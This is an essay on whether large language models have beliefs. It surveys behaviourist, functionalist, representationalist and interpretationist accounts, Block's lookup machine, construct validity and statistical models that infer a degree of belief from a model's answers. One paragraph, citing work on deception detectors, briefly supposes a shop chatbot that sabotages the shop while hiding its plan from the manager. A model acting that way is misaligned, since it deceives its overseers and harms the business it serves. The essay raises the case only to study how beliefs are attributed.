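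Chalmers admits that even a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the apartment. Congdon objects that this weakens any claim about language models, since even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user. He is right that a reader learns very little from "language models have quasi-beliefs". But attributing a particular quasi-belief can still be informative. If a model quasi-believes that it is writing a program for Windows, we can predict which commands it will use, whereas attributing quasi-beliefs to ELIZA doesn't support predictions of this kind.

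Congdon also points out that telling a model to play a villain can reverse its quasi-beliefs at once. This problem is more serious because the phrase "appropriate interpretation scheme" leaves open whether the villain's lines count. A researcher can settle that question by publishing her list of prompts.

The prefix "quasi-" can also smuggle in the opposite finding. Someone who writes that a model "merely quasi-believes" something is claiming that it has no real belief. The definition doesn't settle that, so the claim needs evidence as much as the claim that the model does believe.

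Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, gives a rule for when researchers may use a mental term. By default, they should use an operational label, which names the behaviour they measured. If a model lays out its answers in an orderly way, they call this a "response-organization tendency" and must show that it recurs across runs and rewordings. They may write "conscientiousness-analogous response patterns" only if they argue explicitly that the behaviour plays part of the role that conscientiousness plays in theories of people. To use the unqualified word "conscientiousness", they must prove that the test measures the same thing in the same way in people and in models. For example, a person and a model with the same level of the trait should get the same average score on each question. Lin adds that this standard rarely holds without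 explicit testing.

The cautious label remains true even if the model later fails a related test. Lin cites a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to work out what a character with a mistaken belief would think. It was right 97.5% of the time when the object in the story was in a box, and never when the object was on a box. "Answers the in-the-box stories correctly" is still true of that model, but "understands false beliefs" is now very doubtful.

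Equal scores might not be enough to justify using the human word, though. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin adopts the view that a test is valid only if the attribute exists in the system and causes the score, and warns that good statistics do not show this. A researcher who has shown that her test works the same way in people and models would still have to argue that the word applies to something in the model. For belief, the three labels might be "stable answer", "belief-analogous response pattern" and "belief".

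### Do readers notice the mark?

Adding a star or a prefix to a mental word may not stop readers from drawing the ordinary conclusions from it. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" add to people's tendency to see language models as more human than they are. Someone who reads that a model believes* a drug is safe will probably expect it to recommend the drug and to defend that opinion when questioned. The five conditions only partly support these expectations, because they concern what a model writes.

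Schwitzgebel himself predicts that people will drop the star, because it is hard to pronounce and using the old word loosely is easier. He expects the meaning of "belief" to change gradually until asking whether robots really believe things sounds like a philosopher's quibble. Turing similarly predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. If this happens, a student who reads in a textbook that robots have beliefs could easily mistake the change in usage for a discovery about robots.

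One reply is that plain labels do not prevent this either. Readers of "response-organization tendency" may well still say that the model is tidy. A marked word at least comes with a definition, which a critic can substitute for the word to show that a conclusion does not follow.

The conclusions people usually draw from the word "belief" may also become more accurate over time. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, argues that the need for caution with the word gradually lessens as developers add capabilities. A simple chatbot cannot check whether a particular pot is full of water, but a system with a camera and a robot body can look and change what it says, which is much of what people expect from a believer. Somebody still has to test each expectation separately, because a robot that checks the pot today may have no record of it tomorrow.

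These replies justify using marked terms, but not relying on the mark alone. A definition on the third page does not help someone who reads only the abstract. An author who wants to use the mental word should state, next to the result, which conclusions the result supports. If there is no room for that, the author should use the plain label.

### A definition with its licence attached

The engineers at the shop with the 30-day return period might write the following:

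> "The model answer-believes that the return period is 30 days" means that it gave 30 days as the period in at least 36 of 40 replies. We gave the model each of the 40 prompts once, in a new conversation. The appendix lists the prompts and the model's version and settings. Two readers judged each reply separately. If they disagreed, we counted the reply as a failure.

A program is very unlikely to reach the threshold by luck. One that chose between 30 and 60 days by tossing a coin would reach it, for one figure or the other, about once in five million tests. But a program that gives the right period 90% of the time would pass only about 63% of such tests, so a program that passes once may fail when tested again.

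| Conclusion | What the engineers need besides the definition and the record |
|---|---|
| At most 4 of the 40 replies were failures | Nothing |
| A model with 35 successes does not answer-believe it | Nothing |
| The return period is 30 days | The shop's own rules |
| The model would pass the same test again | Repeated runs |
| It will tell customers 30 days | Evidence that the prompts resemble customers' questions |
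| It will refuse a refund on day 45 | A test of its refund decisions |
| An inner state that represents the period produced the replies | Evidence against other explanations, such as a phrase copied from its instructions |
| It believes this as a person would | A theory of belief, and evidence that the model fits it |
| It has no real belief about the period | A theory of belief, and evidence that the model does not fit it |

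## Whether behaviour is evidence of belief or what belief consists in

A cough is evidence of pneumonia, but many people cough without having it. In contrast, a company that owes more than it owns is insolvent by definition, in one common sense of the word, so there is no hidden condition to look for.

Philosophers disagree about which of these cases belief resembles. Suppose the shop's chatbot tells customers they have 30 days to return goods and refuses refunds after that. If belief is like pneumonia, this behaviour is a symptom, and somebody still has to find out whether a belief caused it. If belief is like insolvency, believing that the period is 30 days just consists in enough behaviour of this kind. Whether a researcher needs evidence about the chatbot's inner workings to say that it has this belief therefore depends on which theory of belief she accepts.

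### Belief as a tendency to act

"Brittle" is a dispositional word because it describes what would happen to a vase if someone dropped it. Gilbert Ryle treated mental words as names for dispositions in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Block (1981) explains in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that, for Ryle, to call a vase brittle is only to say that it breaks easily, and brittleness does not cause it to break. Similarly, Ryle thought that believing the ice is thin means being prone to skate warily and warn other people, among other things.

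Schwitzgebel also holds a dispositional view, but he includes what a believer would think and feel, such as surprise on finding that the ice is thick. His "belief*" keeps only the outward tendencies. He allows that whether someone believes something may have no yes-or-no answer, as with a man who says a bridge is safe but always drives the long way round. The man has some of a believer's tendencies and lacks others.

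On a dispositional account, a belief consists of certain tendencies, so researchers need evidence only to show that a model has them. That evidence is never complete, because most of the relevant situations never arise. But researchers can test more of these situations with a language model than with a person, because they can save a conversation and continue it from the same point in a hundred ways. They might ask for a refund on day 45 in one copy and show the model a leaflet with the wrong refund period in another. A person would remember the previous question.

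Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach raised what Block calls probably the most influential objection to such accounts. Someone who wants an ice cream will take the cone you offer only if she knows it is ice cream, and she may still refuse it because she doesn't want to owe you a favour. The same desire leads to different behaviour depending on her other mental states, so nobody can list the behaviour that belongs to one state by itself. Similarly, a chatbot that believes the refund period is 30 days will refuse a late refund only if it also aims to apply the shop's rules.

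Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, went further by imagining "super-spartans" who have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat when in pain, although they will mention it in a pleasant voice. The "super-super-spartans" pretend not to know what pain is. One of them may think that he will scream and disgrace his family if the pain lasts another minute, but he shows nothing. The super-super-spartans are in pain in the story, although they would not be if pain consisted in behaviour.

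Putnam's explanation is that pain normally causes such behaviour but does not consist in it. He compares pain with polio. After the virus was discovered, doctors said that some patients who had all the symptoms but no virus had not had polio. Suppose that, before the discovery, a doctor had said of such a patient, "This may not be polio." If "polio" then meant the symptoms, he would have been contradicting himself, but it is more natural to say that he would have been right.

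A behaviourist might object that nobody could tell a super-super-spartan from someone who feels nothing. Putnam answers that brain activity can be evidence too. In his story, scientists learn to decode waves from human brains into unspoken thoughts. The same method produces coherent English from the super-super-spartans' brain waves, which would not happen by chance. He admits that later evidence could overturn the conclusion that these are their real thoughts. For example, scientists might find a second kind of wave that decodes into laughter at them for trusting the first.

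*Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms*, a defence of behaviourism, replies that few behaviourists claimed that everyone in pain moans. It attributes to them the weaker claim that being in pain makes some discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave. Putnam's own story includes such a difference. He imagines an ordinary super-spartan who converts to our way of life and starts wincing like anyone else, so even before the conversion it was true that the super-spartan would wince if he converted. But converting involves a change in his values, so a definition that relies on this disposition is no longer purely about behaviour.

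Suppose a developer trains a language model to deny all knowledge of a novel, and it fails every question about the plot. Another developer then retrains it briefly on unrelated conversations, and it describes the plot correctly. The model must have kept the information, because the new training did not contain it. Whether it believed those facts about the plot while it was denying knowledge of the novel depends on whether the definition of belief counts what a model would do after retraining.

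### A role and whatever fills it

The philosopher David Lewis used a combination lock for a bicycle chain to explain another kind of definition. "Unlocked" means the state that results from setting the right combination and that lets the lock open when someone pulls it. This definition describes the state's role but not the mechanism inside the lock. Although we chose what "unlocked" means, we have to examine the lock to discover which physical state has that role. If we take the lock apart, we may find that the state is the alignment of the slots in a row of discs.

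Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, applied this to the mind. He argued that if "pain" means the state with a certain role, and scientists find that a certain brain state has that role, it follows that the brain state is pain. Scientists don't have to adopt that conclusion as a way to simplify their theories, which is how people usually describe statements such as "water is H₂O".

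Lewis defined all the mental words in a theory together, which deals with the ice cream objection. He used a method from the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey. Take a very small theory about the doctor's model, where b is the belief that the patient has kidney disease and g is the goal of protecting the patient:

1. Notes that report poor kidney function cause b.
2. An instruction to protect patients causes g.
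3. b causes the reply "kidney disease" when somebody asks for a diagnosis.
4. b and g together cause a warning against ibuprofen.

Call this theory T(b, g). To get its Ramsey sentence, replace b and g with variables and say that something fits them: there is a state x and a state y such that notes of poor kidney function cause x, the instruction causes y, x causes the reply, and x and y together cause the warning. The sentence contains no mental words. The theory then divides into two parts:

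$$T(b,g)\;\Leftrightarrow\;\exists x\,\exists y\,T(x,y)\;\wedge\;\big[\exists x\,\exists y\,T(x,y)\rightarrow T(b,g)\big]$$

The part before the "and" sign (∧) is the Ramsey sentence, which makes the whole factual claim. The part in brackets only gives the names b and g to whatever states fit, so it is a stipulation. Lewis also required that only one set of states fit the theory, or come close enough to fitting it, because otherwise the names would refer to nothing in particular.

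The Ramsey sentence can be false even when every reply looks right. Suppose the model copies "kidney disease" from an old letter in the notes and warns every patient over 65 against ibuprofen. For a 70-year-old patient with such a letter, the model gives the expected diagnosis and warning. But these have separate causes, so nothing in the model plays the role of b. A researcher could test for this by removing the letter but keeping the blood test results. If the diagnosis disappears and the warning stays, that would be evidence against the claim that one belief produced both.

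The obvious weakness of this small theory is that a twenty-line program could satisfy it. The program would only have to set one switch when the kidney result is low and another when it receives the instruction, and few people would say that it believes anything about the patient. Lewis would answer that the theory leaves out nearly everything we take for granted about belief. He proposed to collect all the commonplaces about how mental states cause one another and cause behaviour, and to define the words for those states by the whole collection. The program fits hardly any of these commonplaces, whereas a language model fits many, and common sense does not settle how many are enough. Researchers still have to choose the theory, and two who choose differently can agree on every fact about a model and disagree about whether it has beliefs.

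*Troubles with Functionalism*, by Block, raised a deeper objection. It describes a robot controlled by an army of people, each doing one small step, who together might reproduce the roles of all a person's mental states. Block doubted that the robot would have a mind. The philosopher William Lycan replied that if you were the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's brain, you would see molecules bouncing around and might doubt that person's mind too. Block conceded that this changes how the example strikes people, but he thought he could avoid the problem by having one person do all the work. The objection is much stronger for pain than for belief, since Block allowed that some systems run by people this way would be intelligent.

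### Belief as a stored representation

Jerry Fodor held that a belief must involve a mental representation as well as play a role. On his view, someone who believes that the shop closes at six has a representation with that meaning, something like a sentence in the head, which guides her reasoning and actions. A system without such representations has no beliefs by definition, however it behaves. Whether a system has them is an empirical matter, and good answers to questions can support the claim that it does but can't prove it. On this view, belief is a hypothetical construct in MacCorquodale and Meehl's sense.

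Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, illustrate what a representationalist would want to know with a case in which a model uses something a user told it earlier. For example, a user says she is a vegetarian, and ten messages later the model suggests a lentil curry. Someone who attributes beliefs when doing so helps predict behaviour might already say that the model formed a belief and used it. A representationalist might agree, but would also look inside the model for something that represents her as a vegetarian and helps to produce the suggestion. Researchers have started to look for such representations with probes, as in Mendozza and Søgaard's *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026). Herrmann and Levinstein proposed their conditions for belief-like representations with this kind of work in mind.

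Containing information isn't enough for belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that we can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, although neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. They add that a representation need not be a belief. Someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant represents herself as a chef, and there is nothing wrong with that if she isn't one, but if she believed it, her belief would be defective because it is false. Hofweber and colleagues take it to be distinctive of belief that its standard of correctness is truth.

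This is a problem for the claim that a model trained only to predict text has beliefs. The function of its internal states is to help it assign the right probabilities to the next token. If a false but simple picture of the world predicts the text better, those states are still working properly. Such a model might represent the world in detail and still have no beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues reply that developers usually train a model further by having people rate its answers. If the raters reward truthful answers, the internal states also have the function of representing the world accurately, and they can become beliefs.

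On this account, whether a model has beliefs depends partly on its training history, so neither its answers nor its activations alone can settle the question. Oddly, if two models had identical weights but only one had acquired them through training for truthfulness, it seems that only that one would have beliefs, even though both would answer every question alike. A researcher who wants to predict what a model will do therefore has little reason to require a particular training history, though someone asking whether models are subject to the standards of rationality may have reason to.

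The best-known objection to requiring a stored representation for belief comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He described a chess program whose opponents could usefully say, "It thinks it should get its queen out early," although the program contained no such statement. People also seem to believe things they have never stored. You probably believe that giraffes don't wear shoes, but you are unlikely to have stored that sentence before reading it here.

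Representationalists usually reply that a belief can be stored or easily worked out from what is stored. You know enough about giraffes and shoes to reach the answer at once. They can say that the chess program's habit with the queen is not a belief, because it results from how the program uses its representations of positions and moves. The reply is reasonable, but it requires deciding how easy is easy enough. If a language model gets the embassy question right only after a page of written reasoning, a representationalist could say either that it already believed the answer or that it has just formed the belief.

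Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for matching internal patterns to beliefs are too fragile, and that researchers should base claims about belief on behaviour. They may be right about the methods, but that does not make representationalism false. Beliefs could still consist in internal representations, even if these methods detect them unreliably.

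### Belief as the best interpretation

You can predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, even if you don't know how it works. Dennett called this the "intentional stance". His *Intentional Systems* (1971) defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes him as saying that we can settle whether something is an intentional system without asking whether it "really" has beliefs.

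In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett gave a fuller account of what makes such attributions correct. He argued that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete listing. Suppose a chatbot gives a thousand differently worded replies about the return period for a purchase. "It answers as if the period were 30 days, except in these four replies" is much shorter than a thousand separate descriptions, so it captures a real pattern. Dennett compared beliefs with centres of gravity. Statements about where an object's centre of gravity is are true or false, even though nobody can find it by cutting the object open.

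Wilder notes in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, as a clock is. To count as having beliefs, a system must be predictable on the assumption that it is at least roughly rational, and so believes what it ought to, given its information and purposes. Without some such standard, a person could explain any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and desires.

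A shop's chatbot might tell a customer 60 days when its instructions say 30. Perhaps it misread the instructions and is trying to help, or perhaps it read them correctly and wants the shop to lose money. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts Dennett's approach and observes that if we know two of a system's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often predict the third. Here we know only the action. If the chatbot also tells the shop's manager 60, a misreading explains both replies, but sabotage explains them only if we also assume that the chatbot is hiding its plan from the manager.

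Goldstein and Lederman (2025) apply interpretationism to language models. As Beckmann and Butlin report their view, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. The attributed set should also be coherent and fairly simple. The same model may speak as a villain in one conversation and as a shop assistant in another, and no simple set of beliefs predicts both. Goldstein and Lederman conclude that attributing beliefs and desires to the model as a whole does not adequately predict its behaviour. Treating each conversation as a separate system gives better predictions, so "this assistant believes that the period is 30 days" could be true in a conversation even if "the model believes it" is not.

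The main objection to interpretationism is that two different sets of beliefs and desires might predict all of a system's behaviour equally well. Dennett accepted this possibility and said that no deeper fact would then settle which set was right. A representationalist will find that hard to accept, because perhaps only one of the sets matches what the system represents. Dennett could reply that such ties are very unlikely over a long history of varied behaviour. They are much more likely after ten questions about Canberra, and in that case an interpretationist should say that there is too little evidence to choose between the sets.

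### Whether interpretation makes every attribution a definition

Even if a successful attribution is all there is to belief, an interpreter can be wrong about what a model believes. The model may not meet the definition being applied, as with the one that gave the same answer on only seven of the ten prompts.

An interpretationist can be wrong about a chatbot in the same way. Suppose engineers say that it believes the return period is 30 days and aims to apply the shop's rules. They can predict that it will give 2 April as the last day to return something bought on 3 March, and that it will correct a leaflet that says 60 days. If it fails at these tasks, they were wrong about its belief, even though they reported its earlier replies correctly. The colleague in the Canberra case could not be wrong in this way because his definition covered only ten answers.

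The accusation would be fair if the engineers explained away every failed prediction by attributing another desire to the chatbot. They might say that it approved a late refund because it wanted to please the customer, and ignored the leaflet because it wanted to be polite. With enough extra desires, no behaviour could count against the attribution. The engineers can avoid this by writing down the attribution and its predictions before the test, and by adding a desire only if it also yields a new prediction.

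Successful predictions do not show what mechanism produces the behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain that interpretationism requires patterns in a system's overall behaviour and no particular internal counterpart. If the shop shortens the returns period to 14 days, the engineers cannot infer from the old attribution that the model has a single stored figure they can change. One part of the model might produce its answers about returns and another its refund decisions.

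Interpretationists can still use evidence from inside a model. If engineers find that the chatbot copies "30 days" from a line in its instructions, they have good reason to predict trouble when that line is missing. An interpretationist treats the inner workings as evidence of how the system will behave, whereas a representationalist reasons from behaviour to the inner workings. Smolin and Wilder, who judge attributions by their predictive success, can therefore say that a sceptic might accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs, because she disagrees about what belief is.

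### A machine that looks up its replies

Block designed a thought experiment to show that intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason, is more than behaviour. He was arguing against a generous version of Turing's idea, which defines intelligence as the capacity to produce sensible replies to any series of remarks. Because it refers to a capacity, the definition still covers intelligent people who are paralysed or who choose to act stupid.

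The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is very large but finite, because the language has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. In Block's thought experiment, programmers pick out all the conversations in which one side's replies are sensible and store them in a machine. To make the replies convincing, they might write what his Aunt Bertha would say. When you type a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. After you reply, it finds those that begin with all three sentences and repeats the process.

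The machine will reply sensibly to anything you type for an hour, so it is intelligent under the definition. Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and stored it. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, and that some ways of producing the right replies, such as this machine's, do not count. On his view, Martians might process information very differently from us and be just as clever.

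A critic could accuse Block of giving "intelligent" a new meaning. Block replies with a story about a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learns this stops thinking of him as a genius. They haven't changed the meaning of "intelligent" in doing so, because the ordinary use of the word already allows for good performance to be misleading.

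The machine is also far too big to build. Block considers an estimate on which there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which gives

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

possible conversations, many more than there are particles in the universe. Whether this matters depends on how one uses behaviour. Someone who treats good conversation as evidence of intelligence can ignore the machine, just as a doctor can ignore a disease that mimics pneumonia but cannot exist. Someone who defines intelligence as the capacity for good conversation cannot, because a definition has to give the right result in imaginary cases too.

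A defender of the definition can consistently accept that Block's machine is intelligent, but must then count looking things up in a long enough list as thought. Dennett suggested also requiring the system to produce its replies without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block answers that this is already a condition on the inner process, so anyone who adds it gives up the claim that behaviour is enough. He also finds the condition unclear, because a cleverly compressed version of his machine might pass if the system only has to delay exponential growth for long enough, while people might fail if it has to avoid that growth altogether.

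An interpretationist about belief faces the same choice, because for an hour the best way to predict the machine is to attribute Aunt Bertha's beliefs to it. The interpretationist can say that the machine has those beliefs, or add a condition on how a system must produce its behaviour to count as having them. Dennett's amendment about intelligence moved towards the second option.

A language model is not Block's machine. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ different inputs of 300 tokens, and a model with a few billion parameters cannot store a separate reply to each. But Block also imagined a hybrid that combines a few stored conversations with simple tricks like those in ELIZA. Similarly, a language model could have memorised its answer about the capital of Australia but work out its answers to less common questions. So we learn little about how a model produced a particular answer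 by showing that it has no complete table.

The table shows how the four accounts treat the same evidence about a model's supposed belief that p.

| Evidence | Dispositional | Functional role | Stored representation | Interpretationist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It answers p under many wordings | Part of the belief itself | Evidence of a state with the right role | Evidence of a representation | Part of the pattern that makes the attribution true |
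| Its choices fit p | Part of the belief itself | Evidence, if one state causes both answers and choices | Evidence that a representation guides action | A successful prediction |
| A probe detects p in its activations | A clue to how it would behave | A candidate for the role | Evidence of a representation, but not of its use | A clue to how it would behave |
| Changing those activations changes its answers and choices | An explanation of the tendency | Strong evidence that the candidate has the role | Strong evidence that the model uses the representation | An explanation of the pattern |
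| It looks up every reply in a table | Irrelevant if all the tendencies remain | Evidence against belief if no single state has the right effects | Evidence against belief | Irrelevant if the predictions keep succeeding |

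## Inferring a belief from what a model says and does

A researcher who treats a model's answers as evidence of a belief is assuming something that nobody has observed, so she needs a reason to assume it. The psychologist Neal Miller gave a good reason in 1959, using thirst in rats as an example. A rat becomes thirsty when it goes without water, eats dry food, or is injected with salt solution. A thirsty rat drinks more, presses a bar faster to get water, and tolerates more bitter quinine in the water before it stops drinking. Connecting each cause directly to each effect takes nine links, while connecting them all through thirst takes six.

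The more causes and effects there are, the more thirst reduces the number of links needed to connect them. Connecting ten causes to ten effects takes 100 direct links but only 20 through thirst. With two of each, it takes four links either way.

The simpler account also rules out some combinations of results, whereas nine separate links would allow any combination. Suppose that all three effects are proportional to thirst. If the injection adds twice as much drinking as the dry food does, it should also add twice as much bar pressing, because both treatments affect bar pressing only through thirst. If it added no more bar pressing than the dry food did, a single state of thirst could not explain both results.

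The six links are compatible with more than one view of what thirst is. Verplanck and Hayes reported in *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule* (1953) that learning theorists largely agreed in treating a drive such as thirst as an intervening variable. These theorists tied it to the hours of deprivation that produce it, to the behaviour that varies with those hours, and implicitly to the drinking that ends it. Someone else could draw the same links and take thirst to be a condition of the rat's body.

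We could simplify our account of the doctor's model in a similar way. A poor blood test, diabetes and old age might each raise the probability of kidney disease that the model states, make it more likely to recommend screening, and change which bets it accepts. A single degree of belief might connect these three facts about the patient to the model's three responses, which would again replace nine links with six. As before, this claim could turn out to be false.

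### A belief that is either there or not

The simplest version of this inference assumes that a model either holds a belief or doesn't. Suppose a researcher asks a language model about 2,000 statements on capital cities, using three differently worded yes/no prompts for each. The model believes half of the statements. It answers yes to any given prompt 90% of the time when it believes the statement and 20% of the time when it doesn't.

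The calculation needs one more assumption, called local independence: once we know whether the model believes a statement, its answer to one prompt tells us nothing more about its answer to another. The belief accounts for all the agreement between the answers, and whatever else affects them is separate for each prompt. We can then multiply the rates. For a statement that gets three yeses,

$$P(\text{belief}\mid \text{3 yeses})=\frac{0.5\times 0.9^3}{0.5\times 0.9^3+0.5\times 0.2^3}=0.989$$

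The table gives the expected numbers of statements. The fifth column shows what they would be if the model still answered yes 55% of the time overall but its three answers were unrelated.

| Yeses | Believed | Not believed | Total | Total if answers are unrelated | Probability of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 729 | 8 | 737 | 333 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 243 | 96 | 339 | 817 | 0.717 |
| 1 | 27 | 384 | 411 | 668 | 0.066 |
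| 0 | 1 | 512 | 513 | 182 | 0.002 |

A single no reduces the probability of belief from 0.989 to 0.717. The answers also agree more often than unrelated answers would, which is a reason to suspect a common state. Three yeses occur with probability 0.369 rather than 0.166, and three noes are also much more common.

In practice, the researcher sees only the answers, not which statements the model believes or the rates of 90% and 20%. She has to find the values that best reproduce how often each pattern of answers occurs. With three prompts that can each have their own rates, she has seven unknowns: the share of statements that the model believes, three yes rates for those statements and three for the rest. There are eight possible patterns of answers, but only seven of their proportions can vary freely because all eight add up to one. Seven unknowns can usually fit seven numbers exactly, so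 a perfect fit would not be evidence that the two states exist.

Adding a fourth prompt lets her test the statistical model. With 16 patterns, 15 proportions can vary, but there are only nine unknowns, two more than before. The difference of six is the number of degrees of freedom, meaning independent ways in which the data could depart from the statistical model.

Local independence fails if two prompts share a quirk that affects the answers to both. In the extreme case, the third prompt is so similar to the second that it always gets the same answer. Three yeses then count as only two, so the probability of belief is 0.953, but the formula still gives 0.989. A researcher who asks fifty near-copies of one question can become almost certain of a belief when the answers provide only as much evidence as one.

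The researcher also can't tell from the mathematics what the two states are. The model might say yes to any statement that sounds familiar, including "Sydney is the capital of Australia". She called the state "belief", but the same numbers would fit if she had called it "familiarity".

*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) uses a two-state model of this kind and addresses the problem by also asking about neighbouring facts. It compares the odds that a belief is "structured" with the odds that it is not, given that the language model gets both the target fact and its neighbours right. A language model that is merely familiar with one sentence is less likely to get the neighbours right.

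Naming a fitted variable before checking what it measures is risky. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that when researchers extract "capabilities" from many models' benchmark scores with the methods psychologists use for human abilities, the resulting variable predicts scores but often mostly tracks the size of the models, which their developers already knew.

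### What else the measure should and should not predict

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, dealt with the same difficulty in tests of people, in cases where a psychologist has no single standard to check a test against. An employer who uses a test to predict sales can compare the scores with actual sales, but nobody has a record of people's true levels of anxiety to compare with scores on an anxiety test.

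In their example, scores on a test X have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none.) If a psychologist only wants to predict sweating, she can stop there. But if she says that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition, because ambitious students would also sweat at the news. If the critic is right, X should predict sweating less well when the students' money is threatened instead.

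Cronbach and Meehl then suppose that scores on X correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, at 0.55 with how badly the student thinks while receiving painful electric shocks, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire. In their example, patients diagnosed with anxiety score highest on average, followed by patients with depression, people with no diagnosis and psychopaths. X barely correlates with social class, career aims or values, which makes it fairly safe to reject academic ambition as the explanation.

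Psychologists call it convergent evidence when a measure agrees with other signs of the same trait, and discriminant evidence when the measure doesn't correlate with things that should be unrelated. Researchers who study language models tend to collect convergent evidence, for example by showing that a model's answers match its choices. If they are measuring whether a model believes a patient has kidney disease, they could look for discriminant evidence by checking that their measure doesn't also predict whether the model thinks the patient has asthma. If it does, they may have measured a general impression that the patient is ill.

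When two measures intended for the same trait disagree, either measure may be faulty, or the two may measure different traits. Cronbach and Meehl point out that the correlation alone is not enough to tell which. They give an example where trusting the older or more direct measure would have been a mistake.

People first judged temperature by touch. They began using mercury to measure heat because it expands in things that feel hot. But different observers also agreed on the mercury reading, samples of the same substance melted at nearly the same reading, and the pressure of a gas rose in almost a straight line with it. The kinetic theory later explained why. By then, people trusted the thermometer over the hand when the two disagreed, although at first their only reason to trust it was that it agreed with the hand.

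Teachers' opinions were the first check on Binet's intelligence test, but psychologists later trusted the test enough to question the teachers. If a child scored 135 and three teachers called him stupid, psychologists would look for something that was holding him back or misleading the teachers. A model's own statement of how probable something is could have the same role as the teachers' opinions. It is the obvious first check on an estimate made from many responses, but if the estimate turned out to be more regular, researchers might start using it to correct the statement.

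### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder produced an estimate of this kind. They replaced the two states with a degree of belief z, which can take any value between 0 and 1. They tested nine models of very different ability, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra.

The models worked on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model read a real person's profile from an American health survey and judged whether that person had chronic kidney disease. The second domain was Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to find out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The model saw what one player knew at some point in a game and judged whether another player was a werewolf. In the third domain, the model predicted which of two versions of a social science experiment would give the higher average result.

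Each case came with sixteen prompts about the same unknown fact. Three asked the model for a probability, either as a number, as one of five phrases between "very unlikely" and "very likely", or as a choice of range. The other thirteen asked for a decision. In the medical domain, one simply asked whether to screen the patient. Four told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3%. Four offered a bet that would win r points if the patient had the disease and lose one point otherwise, and four said that missing a case was r times as bad as screening a healthy person. The values of r were 2, 4, 9 and 19.

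Smolin and Wilder chose these values so that the three kinds of instruction would match. Suppose a bet pays r points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. If the probability of disease is p, the bet is worth taking when the expected gain, rp, is more than the expected loss, 1 − p, which means p must be above 1/(r + 1). The threshold is therefore 33.3% for a bet that pays 2 points and 5% for one that pays 19. The same calculation applies to the costs of errors.

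For a yes/no decision j, they assumed

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{yes}_j\mid z)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\operatorname{logit}(z),\qquad \beta_j>0$$

where logit(z) is the natural logarithm of z/(1 − z). The numbers α and β are estimates from the data, and together they say where the model switches from no to yes and how sharply. If α is 2.2 and β is 2, for example, the model says yes 10% of the time when z is 0.1, half the time when z is 0.25 and 90% of the time when z is 0.5.

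The stated probability scatters around z itself, following

$$\text{stated probability}\sim\operatorname{Beta}\big(z\phi,\,(1-z)\phi\big)$$

This is a bell-shaped or skewed curve between 0 and 1 with an average of z, and a larger φ means less scatter. If z is 0.3 and φ is 20, the standard deviation of the stated figures is 0.1. The formula also fixes the scale of z, so a value of 0.3 can be read as a 30% degree of belief.

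The requirement that β be positive matters because, without restrictions on how z affects the answers, a single number could encode any behaviour. For example, its first sixteen decimal places could list the sixteen answers. When β is positive, a higher degree of belief that the patient is ill can only make the model more likely to screen, which is part of what people mean by "belief". Smolin and Wilder also assumed local independence, so z has to account for all the agreement between the sixteen answers about a patient.

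### How well one number predicts the rest

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formulas to most of the cases and kept a fifth of them for testing. For each test case, they estimated z from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the same in reverse. To score the predictions, they took pairs of cases in which the model's responses differed and measured how often the prediction put them in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' responses. Predictions for less capable models scored much lower.

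These predictions still relied on having seen the same kind of decision in other cases. A harder test used instructions that the formulas had never been fitted to. Smolin and Wilder gave all the decisions the same α and β and put in the threshold τ that the instruction implied:

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{yes}_j\mid z)=\alpha+\beta\,\big[\operatorname{logit}(z)-\operatorname{logit}(\tau_j)\big]$$

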